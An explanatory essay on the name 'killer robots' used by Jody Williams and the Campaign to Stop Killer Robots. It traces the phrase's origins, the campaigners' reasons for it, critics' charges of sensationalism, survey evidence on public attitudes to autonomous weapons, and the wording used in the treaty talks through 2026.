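# Jody Williams and the name "killer robots": the campaign's choice of words, its critics and the evidence

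## The weapons, the campaign and where the name came from

Jody Williams is an American peace activist who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition she had coordinated from the start. Its work led to the Mine Ban Treaty of the same year, which governments negotiated outside the United Nations to outlaw anti-personnel landmines. In 2006 Williams and five other women who had won the peace prize set up the Nobel Women's Initiative, which supports women's groups working against war and violence. In 2012 she helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the campaign"), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

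### Killer robots, drones and LAWS

A *fully autonomous weapon* is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The campaign's public name for it is "killer robot". Many people who hear the phrase picture a drone, and Williams has had to correct them from the beginning. In Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, an American news broadcast of November 2012, she told the presenter Amy Goodman that killer robots are "quite different, in that there is no man in the loop". The loop is the chain of steps from finding a target to firing on it.

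She gave a fuller version in 2015, in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. A drone can fly thousands of miles by itself, she said, but a person on a base looks at the target on a screen and pushes the buttons that release the missiles. She then asked Goodman to imagine a drone programmed differently, which takes off, flies around, decides that the room they are sitting in is a target and blows it up. In Williams's sense, a killer robot is a machine of any shape that, like the second drone, chooses and attacks targets by itself.

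Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch and is married to Williams, told Goodman in 2012 that the organisation had criticised how the Obama administration used drones, but that it objected to fully autonomous weapons themselves. It is not always clear which weapons count as fully autonomous. When Goodman played a Samsung Techwin promotional video for a robotic guard system, Goose said the system was not yet fully autonomous because a human could still override it, though he doubted that a human would.

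Goose reported at the time that most roboticists expected fully autonomous weapons to take ten, twenty or thirty years, though some thought cruder versions could arrive much sooner. The campaign therefore asked for a *pre-emptive ban*, one that states adopt before a weapon comes into general use. The word "pre-emptive" fits less well now. Inter Press Service's *Killer Robots* (2025) reported that armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that such weapons exist and that some current conflicts already involve them. Campaigners also state their demand as a requirement for *meaningful human control*, meaning that a person must have real control over the choice of target and the use of force.

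Diplomats call these weapons *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, or LAWS. The subject first came before the United Nations Human Rights Council in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report calling for national moratoria. It then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework in Geneva for restricting or prohibiting particular weapons. In November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 CCW states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on LAWS the following May. The talks have continued since, and Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, described the CCW as the main venue of the debate. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result, a difficulty pointed out in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019).

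The two names refer to nearly the same weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator, treated them as synonyms in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020). According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the states' expert group has not adopted a formal definition, but its debate has centred on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves after activation. The campaign's definition differs only in wording. Journalists use "killer robots" more loosely. Inter Press Service opened its article on killer robots with algorithms that had generated lists of up to 37,000 targets in Gaza. SIPRI noted that software that helps people choose targets falls outside the Geneva negotiators' working description. It also falls outside Williams's contrast, as long as a person still decides whether to fire.

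### How the campaign began

Williams told her version of the story in *Jody Williams*, a 2014 interview with Adam Smith, the host of a Nobel Prize podcast. She was writing an article about how the CIA and the American military used drones to kill people outside the law. In her research she came across the idea that drones would be the Model T of a new class of weapons, and that later models would decide on their own to kill. "Horrified and terrified", she went into her kitchen and started talking to Goose about it. She told Smith that the prospect scared her more than nuclear weapons did. That surprised her, because she had grown up practising how to hide under a school desk from a nuclear attack, and as a child had wished her family had the money to build a bomb shelter.

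*Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011), published in spring 2011, is mostly about the legality of CIA killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and about the civilian dead. It cites a count of 222 reported drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and January 2011. A short section near the end covers fully autonomous weapons. In it, Williams responded to Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, who had told Congress that the moral hazards of unmanned systems called for better informing and monitoring the officials who make national security decisions. Williams argued that this did not go far enough for machines that fight on their own, and she asked for an outright ban.

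She began and ended the article with *The Terminator*, one of her favourite films, about a future war between humans and machines. But the words "killer robots" appear only in an endnote, in the title of a newspaper piece she cites. Her own term was "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". In 2014 she recalled talking to Goose about killer robots, but she may have been using a name that came later.

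Williams told Smith that some organisations had made statements about the problem, "but nobody was bringing people together to work on it". She persuaded Goose that they should gather groups they knew from earlier campaigns and form a steering committee. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss what to do about military investment in artificial intelligence. The two accounts are broadly consistent. At the meeting, held in New York on 19 October 2012, representatives of seven organisations agreed to establish the campaign.

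A month later, on 19 November, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on the killing of civilians. It also argued that holding anyone accountable for harm the weapons did would be hard, and that the law would be less able to deter future violations.

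Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who had followed the issue since 2007, commented on the report the same day on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She thought it mattered partly because of who had published it. In her research, the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross was the best single predictor of whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She also credited the report with clearing up people's confusion between fully autonomous weapons and drones. *Losing Humanity* distinguished between weapons with a human "in the loop", who must give the order to fire, weapons with a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop an attack, and weapons with no human in the loop at all.

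The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. On 22 April, 60 people from 33 organisations met for a day to plan, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of disarmament campaigns, opens with a "friendly" humanoid robot walking across Parliament Square the next day, handing out bumper stickers. By then the steering committee had grown from seven organisations to nine, including the Nobel Women's Initiative.

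Williams said in November 2012 that she envisaged a campaign very similar to the one against landmines. Such campaigns rely on *stigma*, or shared moral disgust at a weapon, to make it harder for governments to defend or use it. In 2014 she told Smith that the military and the arms industry had expected to "sail right along" and were now aware of the public's horror.

### The phrase before the campaign

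The name is older than the campaign. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had used it five years earlier as the title of a journal article, *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom a court should try for the crime. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and argued that none of them could fairly be held responsible. He concluded that sending such weapons into war would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. His usual term was the more sober "autonomous weapon system". Where he did write of killer robots, he conceded that the idea might seem "something out of science fiction", then listed the systems that armies already had or would soon get.

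Sparrow had a more sophisticated machine in mind than the campaign does. He was mainly concerned with a system that had something like beliefs and values of its own and could learn from experience, which would make it hard to predict. He thought a "fire and forget" missile that merely pursues its target raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The campaign's definition requires neither beliefs nor learning. At the London launch Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, described killer robots as computer-directed weapons and denied that they were "self-willed". Between 2007 and 2013 the phrase passed from philosophers to campaigners and came to cover much simpler machines.

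Sharkey did much to bring the subject to public attention. In an early warning, *Robots at war*, he objected to handing decisions about human deaths to "machines that are not bright enough to be called stupid", and called for international discussion and legislation before it was too late. In June 2009 the website of the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, published his article "March of the Killer Robots", which Williams cites in her endnote. Reporters were already using science fiction to make the topic vivid. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter traced references to *The Terminator* and the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in press coverage of autonomous weapons back to 2007.

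Those references made it harder for concerned scientists to find allies. Sharkey co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers that began raising its concerns in 2009 and proposed an international norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin the following year. Carpenter found that when the network asked humanitarian disarmament groups for help, they refused because of the hype. They worried that people would take the issue for science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. Until 2012, she wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the advocacy community had "virtually ignored" the scientists' calls for a ban. She had used this neglect as a case study in a 2011 article. Its abstract, which she posted in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large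 Rocks*, lists autonomous weapons among the arms that campaigners had left alone.

*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) drew on Carpenter's in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and her observation at their events. She had good access, but campaigners' accounts of why their organisations once turned a cause down may differ from a record of the decision. One document from the period does support her explanation. As she pointed out, the earliest statement on autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation conceded that "some may dismiss" the development as science fiction, but insisted that it was coming closer. This suggests that the organisation expected the objection.

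Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen ask why the groups eventually said yes. Under the usual theories they shouldn't have, because the weapons had no victims yet, no government had offered to sponsor the cause, and two other global weapons campaigns were already absorbing attention and money. They argue that campaigns begin when time and resources come free among a small circle of disarmament professionals, and when those professionals and their employers compete to be first on a new issue. Science fiction has little to do with this explanation. Since two campaigns were already running in 2013, their account has to rely mostly on competition. It may well explain why the refusals ended when they did, but it doesn't refute Carpenter's explanation of why the groups had refused.

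The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare in May 2011. In spring 2012 Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons and humanitarian law, became the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. Human Rights Watch then published a report with "Killer Robots" in its subtitle. Its press release used the phrase more cautiously, referring to future weapons "sometimes called" killer robots. Sebastian Smith's *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (2012), published by the news agency AFP the same day, was less cautious and called the weapons "Hollywood-style robots" in its first sentence.

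## Why the campaign says "killer robots"

In *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014), an article on the American technology news site Nextgov, Mary Wareham recalled that Human Rights Watch had put the phrase in the title of its 2012 report "to be provocative and get attention". She called this "shameless campaigning and advocacy", and said the phrase had seemed a good way to begin the dialogue. She was explaining the report's title, not the coalition's name, but both date from the autumn of 2012 and Human Rights Watch was involved in both. The issue had lacked attention while humanitarian groups ignored the scientists' warnings.

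Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, accepted the name on similar grounds. His company's clients included the Canadian and American militaries, and it had just come out publicly against killer robots. Gariepy found the name a little sensationalist and, as an engineer, not specific enough, but he was willing to use it "if that's what society needs to address this issue".

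Campaigners also told Charli Carpenter, who reported it in Good Authority, that they used the phrase in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. Even a child knows the words "killer" and "robot", but most people need help with "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Williams also believes in plain talk. In *Jody Williams*, her 2014 interview with Adam Smith, she said that people are so used to lies that "when somebody speaks straight to them in normal language, it's quite stunning". She was describing her leadership style, not defending the name. She also told Smith that she would never tell even a white lie in a public campaign, because people who suspect one will not want to take part. By that standard, the name has to be accurate as well as simple.

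The phrase "killer robots" is simple, but people don't always understand it. In 2015, two years after the campaign's launch, Amy Goodman warned Williams on Democracy Now! that half the audience would have no idea what she was talking about. A newcomer can gather from the phrase that a machine kills people, but not the campaign's objection, which is that no person chose the target.

"Killer" is also too narrow a word. According to Nextgov, Clearpath counted only robots that could decide to use lethal force, while Human Rights Watch counted any robot that could choose to use force against a person. Williams told Goodman about a flying robot that someone had fitted with tear gas for crowd control. The diplomats' name is too narrow for the same reason. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016) records that Switzerland asked at the Geneva talks of April 2016 whether the word "lethal" was necessary,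 since less-than-lethal weapons mattered too. Wareham told Nextgov that there had been "a push away from" settling on one definition. The article attributed this partly to the different aims of the organisations involved, and a loose name probably suited them.

Wareham's most political argument was that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot". A minister would find it more embarrassing to defend killer robots than research into autonomy, and the campaign hopes to turn that embarrassment into stigma.

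The argument depends on people using the name, but in Geneva they mostly don't. At the 2016 talks, the United States spoke favourably about increasing autonomy in weapons, citing precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel suggested that lethal autonomous weapons systems might bring military and humanitarian advantages. At least sixteen states, including these two, said that such weapons did not yet exist. In an interview from around the same time, *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'* (Mitra, 2016), Williams attributed this to governments not wanting a treaty to cover the autonomous defensive systems they already had. If she was right, a government can avoid looking "pro-killer-robot" by describing its weapons as something else.

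Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, worried that the subject would attract the wrong sort of attention. He told Carpenter that campaigners had learned from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*, that if someone calls you a name "you make it your armor". People who hear about autonomous weapons think of science fiction even if no one mentions it, so Garlasco thought it best to bring it up immediately and then move on to the real world.

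Carpenter went further and presented the adoption of the name as a response to sensational press coverage and accusations of scaremongering. The timing only partly supports this. Reporters were writing about the Terminator long before 2012, but the coalition had its name before it launched, when it had few critics. At most, campaigners were preparing for ridicule they expected. Garlasco's reason also fits poorly with Wareham's, since she wanted the phrase to provoke people and he wanted it to make a joke less damaging. Different people in a coalition may well have liked the name for different reasons.

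Nextgov's article adds that the name "killer robot" makes a weapon's harm plain, whereas armed forces and arms makers often give weapons mild names. It does not attribute this argument to anyone in the campaign. The American "Peacekeeper" missile could carry warheads with a total yield of up to 3,000 kilotons, roughly two hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and Israel Aerospace Industries named a missile Gabriel, after the angel. The article cites a researcher, Charles Kauffman, who argues that more powerful weapons get milder names, to soften the idea of the damage.

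The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats, whose term at least includes the word "lethal". The softer language is in the definitions. An opinion essay in Common Dreams (2022) objected to "engage" as a military euphemism for killing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) has used the word too, in a press release of 12 May that described weapons that would "select and engage targets". In a joint statement the same day, Williams and other Nobel peace laureates wrote "select and attack".

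### Williams on her opponents' words

Williams has used the name for more than a decade, apparently without ever explaining it. She gave a TEDxGateway talk called "Killer Robots & Human Security". In her essay *PART II: Killer Robots*, written for a Georgetown University journal, she uses "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons" interchangeably. At a United Nations press conference in October 2019, she said that these weapons were "crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon" and that "a machine is not a moral anything". The Associated Press story about the press conference in Military Times includes no comment from her on the name.

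Williams has had more to say about the other side's vocabulary. In *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, Williams (2015) wrote that if the word "inevitable" were a mallet, it would have beaten campaigners into the ground long ago. She argued that people see no point in challenging something they believe is inevitable. She also objected to "premature", the word some states used for any move beyond informal talks because the technology was so complex. She answered that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why nuclear weapons should be banned. In her *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (2015), issued in October, she complained of "academic and legal circumlocutions" that encouraged people to think nobody could stop the technology.

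By 2016 Williams had lost patience with arguments about definitions. She told Shreerupa Mitra that the confusion at the talks was "purposeful" and that the disputes were "just ploys", since negotiators never finish defining a weapon until the end of negotiations. Her own working definition contrasted the weapons with drones, as she usually did. In the Georgetown essay she again dismissed the argument that states cannot prohibit a weapon they cannot define, calling it "diversionary".

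These remarks suggest that Williams would defend the name as a plain alternative to evasive language. Her account of the landmine campaign on Democracy Now! also suggests this. She said its members had stopped the weapons from seeming "like an esoteric thing in the U.N.", and she remembered negotiators who would spend a whole day turning a comma into a semicolon and "call it work". But some disputes about definitions are legitimate. Williams conceded to Mitra that there were "complexities" within her own definition, and said that one could argue about systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Treaty drafters must decide whether to cover those systems, and the name "killer robots" doesn't help them decide.

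### Two vocabularies and a friendly robot

Campaigners have never expected the name to do that. Carpenter found that in reports, and when talking to governments and military lawyers, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", "meaningful human control", and "proportionality and distinction". The last two are rules of war that require an attacker to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians, and to tell civilians from combatants. Even in press releases, campaigners moved quickly from an eye-catching title to science and law. Carpenter reported that they thought of this as "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue.

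Two releases from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots support Williams's account. *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015) uses the blunt name in its headline, and its first sentence is about weapons that "would select and attack targets without further human intervention". *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* is about the May 2014 statement in which the laureates endorsed a ban on "fully autonomous weapons".

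Some campaigners separate the two vocabularies less strictly than others. Wareham's report on the 2016 talks mostly uses "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but she also noted that the Philippines had spoken "on killer robots" for the first time. Williams hardly separates them. She wrote her attack on the word "inevitable" for a bulletin about the Geneva talks and used "killer robots" throughout. Her October 2015 statement is nearly identical to *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, her article for the general public in Vice, and in both she switches between "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons systems". In the Vice article she adds a passage on policing, noting that North Dakota had made it legal for police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets.

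The campaign chose its images to counteract its name. Its mascot was a friendly, harmless robot called David Wreckham, a pun on the footballer David Beckham, and its logo showed gears and crosshairs rather than a film-style robot with glowing eyes. Carpenter reported that campaigners had discussed these choices carefully and wanted to separate the issue from Hollywood in people's minds. Wareham told her, "We're not talking about the Terminator", and said the campaign had made this point in its first press release and kept repeating it. Wareham blamed the "silly headlines" on media that hadn't grown up, and said the campaigners used humour to show they loved robots and only objected to arming them.

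Williams's own language only partly fits this policy. She had opened her 2011 article on drones with *The Terminator*, and in 2015 she told Goodman that the campaign had launched with "our friendly killer robot". The mascot was harmless and so didn't meet the campaign's own definition of a killer robot, which was presumably the joke. In October 2019 campaigners also took a robot to the United Nations, where it appeared before the press and spoke out against killer robots at a side event for member states, so the humour was meant for governments as well as the public.

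### The wording in 2025 and 2026

The coalition now calls itself simply Stop Killer Robots, but its description of itself has changed more than its name. At the launch in 2013, according to Mines Action Canada, it was concerned with "fully autonomous weapons, also called 'killer robots'", and wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban". On the *About Us* page of its current website, it says it seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". It no longer describes the weapons as "fully" autonomous or the ban as "pre-emptive", and "regulate" implies that some autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules.

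The same page uses a newer phrase, "digital dehumanisation", for technology that reduces people to data. Yanitra Kumaraguru used it when she spoke to diplomats for Stop Killer Robots (2025) in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York on 17 October 2025. She described the coalition's aims in almost exactly the same words as the web page. The campaign's press releases end with the same sentences, so it now uses some of its diplomatic vocabulary with every audience.

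The Geneva talks require a more specialised vocabulary. In its *Statement on Box V* of 4 March 2026, Stop Killer Robots commented on part of the "rolling text", the draft that negotiators keep revising. The campaign welcomed a paragraph on measures that would contribute to "users' functional understanding of systems", and called such understanding a key component of meaningful human control. Few people outside the talks could follow the statement without help.

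The headlines have become more sober too. In autumn 2026 Stop Killer Robots announced that 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution "on autonomous weapons", and then published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch had put "killer robots" in a title in 2012 to get attention. On 12 November 2026 it issued *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, although its web page on the subject is still headed "Killer Robots". A few headlines don't prove a change of policy, but news about votes and draft treaties mostly interests people who already know what autonomous weapons are and don't need a provocative phrase to keep reading.

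Journalists use the phrase in any case. On the same day as the Human Rights Watch release, Common Dreams published *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) with "Killer Robots" in the headline, while the Amnesty International official quoted in the article said "autonomous weapons systems". In August, Keaten (2026) used the official term in an Associated Press story, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, and explained that people often call the weapons "killer robots".

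Campaigners still use the blunt name when they want the public to act. WeMove Europe's *Stop Killer Robots* (2026), a petition by a separate European group, begins its appeal with "Killer robots. Machines. Deciding who lives and who dies." Its demands are in legal language: a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, a ban on systems with effects that nobody can reliably predict, and rules to ensure meaningful human control. On its home page, Stop Killer Robots invites visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", although the treaty it describes elsewhere on the site would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The two descriptions are consistent if "killer robots" means only the weapons the treaty would prohibit. But the campaign also uses the phrase for the whole subject, so a visitor who signs could easily think the treaty would ban every autonomous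 weapon.

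## The charge of sensationalism and the replies to it

### Whether the name frightens people

In February 2013, two months before the campaign launched, the *Forbes* contributor Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics" to simplify a legally, morally and technically complex question. He thought the "killer robots meme" was central to its case. Others repeated the charge at the Geneva meeting of May 2014. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who defends autonomous weapons, said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. Carpenter, who reported both remarks in Good Authority, noted that no campaigner had mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in arguments on the floor; the speakers who brought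 up science fiction were defending the weapons.

Frightening the public into rejecting autonomous weapons would do most harm if the weapons saved civilian lives. *Killer robots? Getting LAWS right* (2015), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's blog, warned that the "killer robots" rhetoric could hold back weapons that were more precise than soldiers. Such machines might process information faster, watch an area for longer and be free of the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement.

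Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva that McNeal's charge makes sense only if people fear the weapons more when someone calls them killer robots. To test this, she surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2013 through the polling firm YouGov. She first asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question about weapons in dry military language, and half read one about "lethal robots". She then asked about a campaign for a ban, calling it either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and any differences were within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample opposed them strongly.

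This is good evidence against a large effect. But with 500 people in each group, a gap of about six percentage points could still be due to chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also tested the campaign's name less directly than Carpenter's later summary suggests. "Killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign. The question about the weapons used "lethal robots", and both versions told people that a machine would choose the targets, which may be the alarming part. One survey question also cannot show how years of headlines affect people.

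Carpenter also used the survey to test whether films influenced opinion. She asked everyone which blockbusters they had seen, including *The Terminator*, but put this question to half the sample before the one about weapons and to the other half after it. She reported that neither the reminder nor having seen the films had a significant effect. Most opponents gave moral reasons, mentioning human judgement, accountability for mistakes and the danger that a tyrant might use the machines. In an earlier post on Duck of Minerva, she reported that people with military ties, who are probably not the most easily frightened by a name, were more strongly opposed than the general public, and serving troops most of all.

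In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised in Good Authority, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young again found that the name made no difference, this time after using statistical methods to check for other influences. The sample size and design match those of the 2013 survey, so this looks like a closer analysis of the same answers rather than a second experiment.

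The new analysis found one exception. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the survey had asked about films first. Because the order of the questions was random, the reminder itself seems to have had some effect on them, though fans may also oppose the weapons for reasons unrelated to films. McNeal's charge may therefore be true of a small group, but Young and Carpenter found no such effect in the sample as a whole.

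In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) tested arguments for the weapons instead of names for them. When he asked a version of Carpenter's question without added context, 48 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition was "contextual", and thought it too early to claim that the weapons violated "the dictates of the public conscience", a standard in the laws of war that Human Rights Watch had invoked.

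Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had led his respondents by offering them possible benefits and none of the drawbacks, such as civilian deaths or machines going haywire. She also pointed out that 50 per cent remained opposed even after hearing the favourable case. This is an odd figure to rely on because it is higher than the 48 per cent who were opposed without hearing that case, though the two numbers may not come from comparable groups.

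Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he had started from Carpenter's finding of public opposition and wanted to test how firm it was. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and he expected that describing them as worse would increase opposition. He also argued that most people know little about the subject, so their answers may not reflect settled opinions. This weakens any claim that the public has made up its mind, but it doesn't support McNeal, because Horowitz changed people's minds by giving them reasons, whereas Carpenter had changed the label and found almost no effect.

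Most of these findings are about Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that existing experiments rarely include non-Americans, and that many describe "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), published in May, reports a much wider survey. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. The defence system came last in every country, so people single out fully autonomous killing even when the question doesn't mention killer robots.

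Still, they did not reject it outright. The average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. This is milder than the majority opposition Carpenter found in 2013, but the two surveys are hard to compare. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable than a machine that decides whom to kill, and they called their wording conservative. They also didn't test the campaign's name for the weapons, and their respondents had lived through more than a decade of headlines about killer robots.

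### Mockery and press coverage

Another objection was that the name made the issue seem like a joke. In July 2015 thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Karlin Lillington wrote about it in The Irish Times' *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*. She supported the cause and accepted that "killer robots" attracts more attention than "autonomous weapons", but she thought it fixed a serious issue in people's minds as "a kind of jovial silly season topic". Worse, she thought, it might make some people look forward to a future that resembled their favourite films.

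Lillington's best evidence was a Live Science headline, "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over, Stephen Hawking & Elon Musk Say". The letter had warned that people and governments would use such robots for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group, not that the robots would take over.

But the letter is a poor example to use against the campaign's name. The passages Lillington quoted used the sober term "autonomous weapons", and headline writers added "killer robots". Carpenter reported in Good Authority that campaigners had the same trouble with their opinion pieces. Editors usually choose the headlines and pictures, and writers she had spoken to were often dismayed to find their arguments illustrated with Hollywood images. A more sober name would not have prevented this, though the campaign had little reason to complain when editors used its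 own phrase.

There is little evidence on whether the name made people take the issue less seriously. In 2013 a reader of Duck of Minerva raised a worry similar to Lillington's, suggesting to Carpenter that comic-book language would help opponents belittle the subject. She replied that the label had made little difference either way. But her survey measured whether people opposed the weapons, and people can oppose a weapon while finding it faintly ridiculous. Lillington's fear that film fans would welcome the weapons looks weaker, since Young and Carpenter found that the keenest fans were more opposed than other people.

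A few jokes might be acceptable if the name brought press coverage, but Carpenter has given two different answers on whether it did. In 2013 she wrote in Duck of Minerva that the name did "seem to have an impact on media coverage", and told a reader that campaigners had always meant it mainly to engage the media, "which seems to have worked". A year later, in Good Authority, she called it a myth that the issue got media attention because of the name. "Actually, it's the other way around," she wrote, arguing that reporters had been using science fiction to cover the subject long before the campaign existed.

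The earlier answer fits the evidence better. Reporters didn't need campaigners to make them think of *The Terminator*, but they might have written fewer stories about a campaign with a duller name. Even *Killer robots? Getting LAWS right*, which argued for dropping the phrase, credited the "provocative branding" with starting an important conversation. It also dated the surge of attention to the 2012 Human Rights Watch report.

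It is unclear how much of that attention was due to the name. The phrase, the report and the backing of a famous organisation all appeared together, and none of these writers counted news stories in a way that could separate their effects. The 2015 letter also drew wide coverage, which Lillington attributed largely to the signatures of Hawking and Musk. In her October 2015 statement, Williams credited the campaign with building "strong media coverage" but did not mention its name.

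### What the words suggest about the machines

Stuart Russell wants a treaty but thinks the name "killer robots" is misleading. In Issues in Science and Technology, he complained that the media's Terminator-style robots make people wrongly believe that autonomous weapons are science fiction and that the danger lies in a computer system becoming conscious, hating humans and trying to kill everyone. He explained that the relevant autonomy is the kind a chess program has. Its programmers don't choose its moves. Once someone presses "start", it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and calculates what to do. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up, which the person who launched it could not have known at the time.

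In *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the researchers Chatila and Tessier similarly argued that "killer robot" suggests a machine that intends to kill and may even be conscious. They pointed out that nobody talks of "killer missiles". They called this "the rhetoric of pathos" and thought it prevented ethical discussion because it was meant to provoke public rejection.

"Killer" need not imply intention, since people also speak of killer diseases and killer heatwaves. But robots in films usually do have intentions, and at the London launch Noel Sharkey had to explain that the real ones would not have wills of their own. None of the experiments can show how many people think killer robots would have intentions, because none asked respondents what they thought a killer robot was. Respondents could misunderstand the phrase and still answer as they would have about autonomous weapons.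 The closest evidence is that few of Carpenter's respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. But they had just read a question describing the weapons, unlike someone who only glances at a headline.

The diplomats' vocabulary has problems too. Chatila and Tessier objected to "autonomous" because specialists use it for machines that react to predefined signals, machines that adjust their path towards a target they recognise, and machines that search an area for anything with certain features. They preferred to ask which functions a computer performs, within what limits, and how it shares authority with a human operator. Those questions are the right way to examine a weapon, but they would make a poor slogan. Ryan Gariepy, the engineer who told Nextgov that the name was imprecise, backed the campaign anyway.

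Russell's experience suggests that the weapons sounded like fiction partly because campaigners described them as decades away, and not only because of the name. He recalled that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were still saying that the weapons could arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Williams acknowledged to Mitra in 2016 that the campaign used to say the weapons were a couple of decades away, and that roboticists had replied, "you are crazy".

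Russell evidently did not mind frightening people, as long as they feared the right kind of machine. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny armed quadcopters hunt down members of Congress and students. CNN called it the year's "most nightmarish, dystopian film", and Russell was pleased that stills from it gradually replaced Terminators in the press. But avoiding humanoid robots did not protect him from the charge of sensationalism either. When the film was first shown in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

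### "Complex", "premature" and "inevitable"

Some diplomats objected to the demand for a ban more than to the name. They said the technology was too complex and that it was premature to move beyond informal talks. *Killer robots? Getting LAWS right* set out the best case for waiting. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition, and that the possible weapons ranged from missile defences already in service to machines with human-like reasoning, which nobody had built. It also argued that nothing in the laws of war reserved lethal decisions for humans, and that a ban drafted too early could outlaw useful defences or stop research that might protect civilians.

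Williams had replies to these arguments, though she does not appear to have answered the word "sensationalist" directly. In her April 2015 article she wrote that she could oppose nuclear weapons without being a nuclear physicist, and a year later she told Mitra, "I do not have to build a killer robot to understand the difference" between one and a drone.

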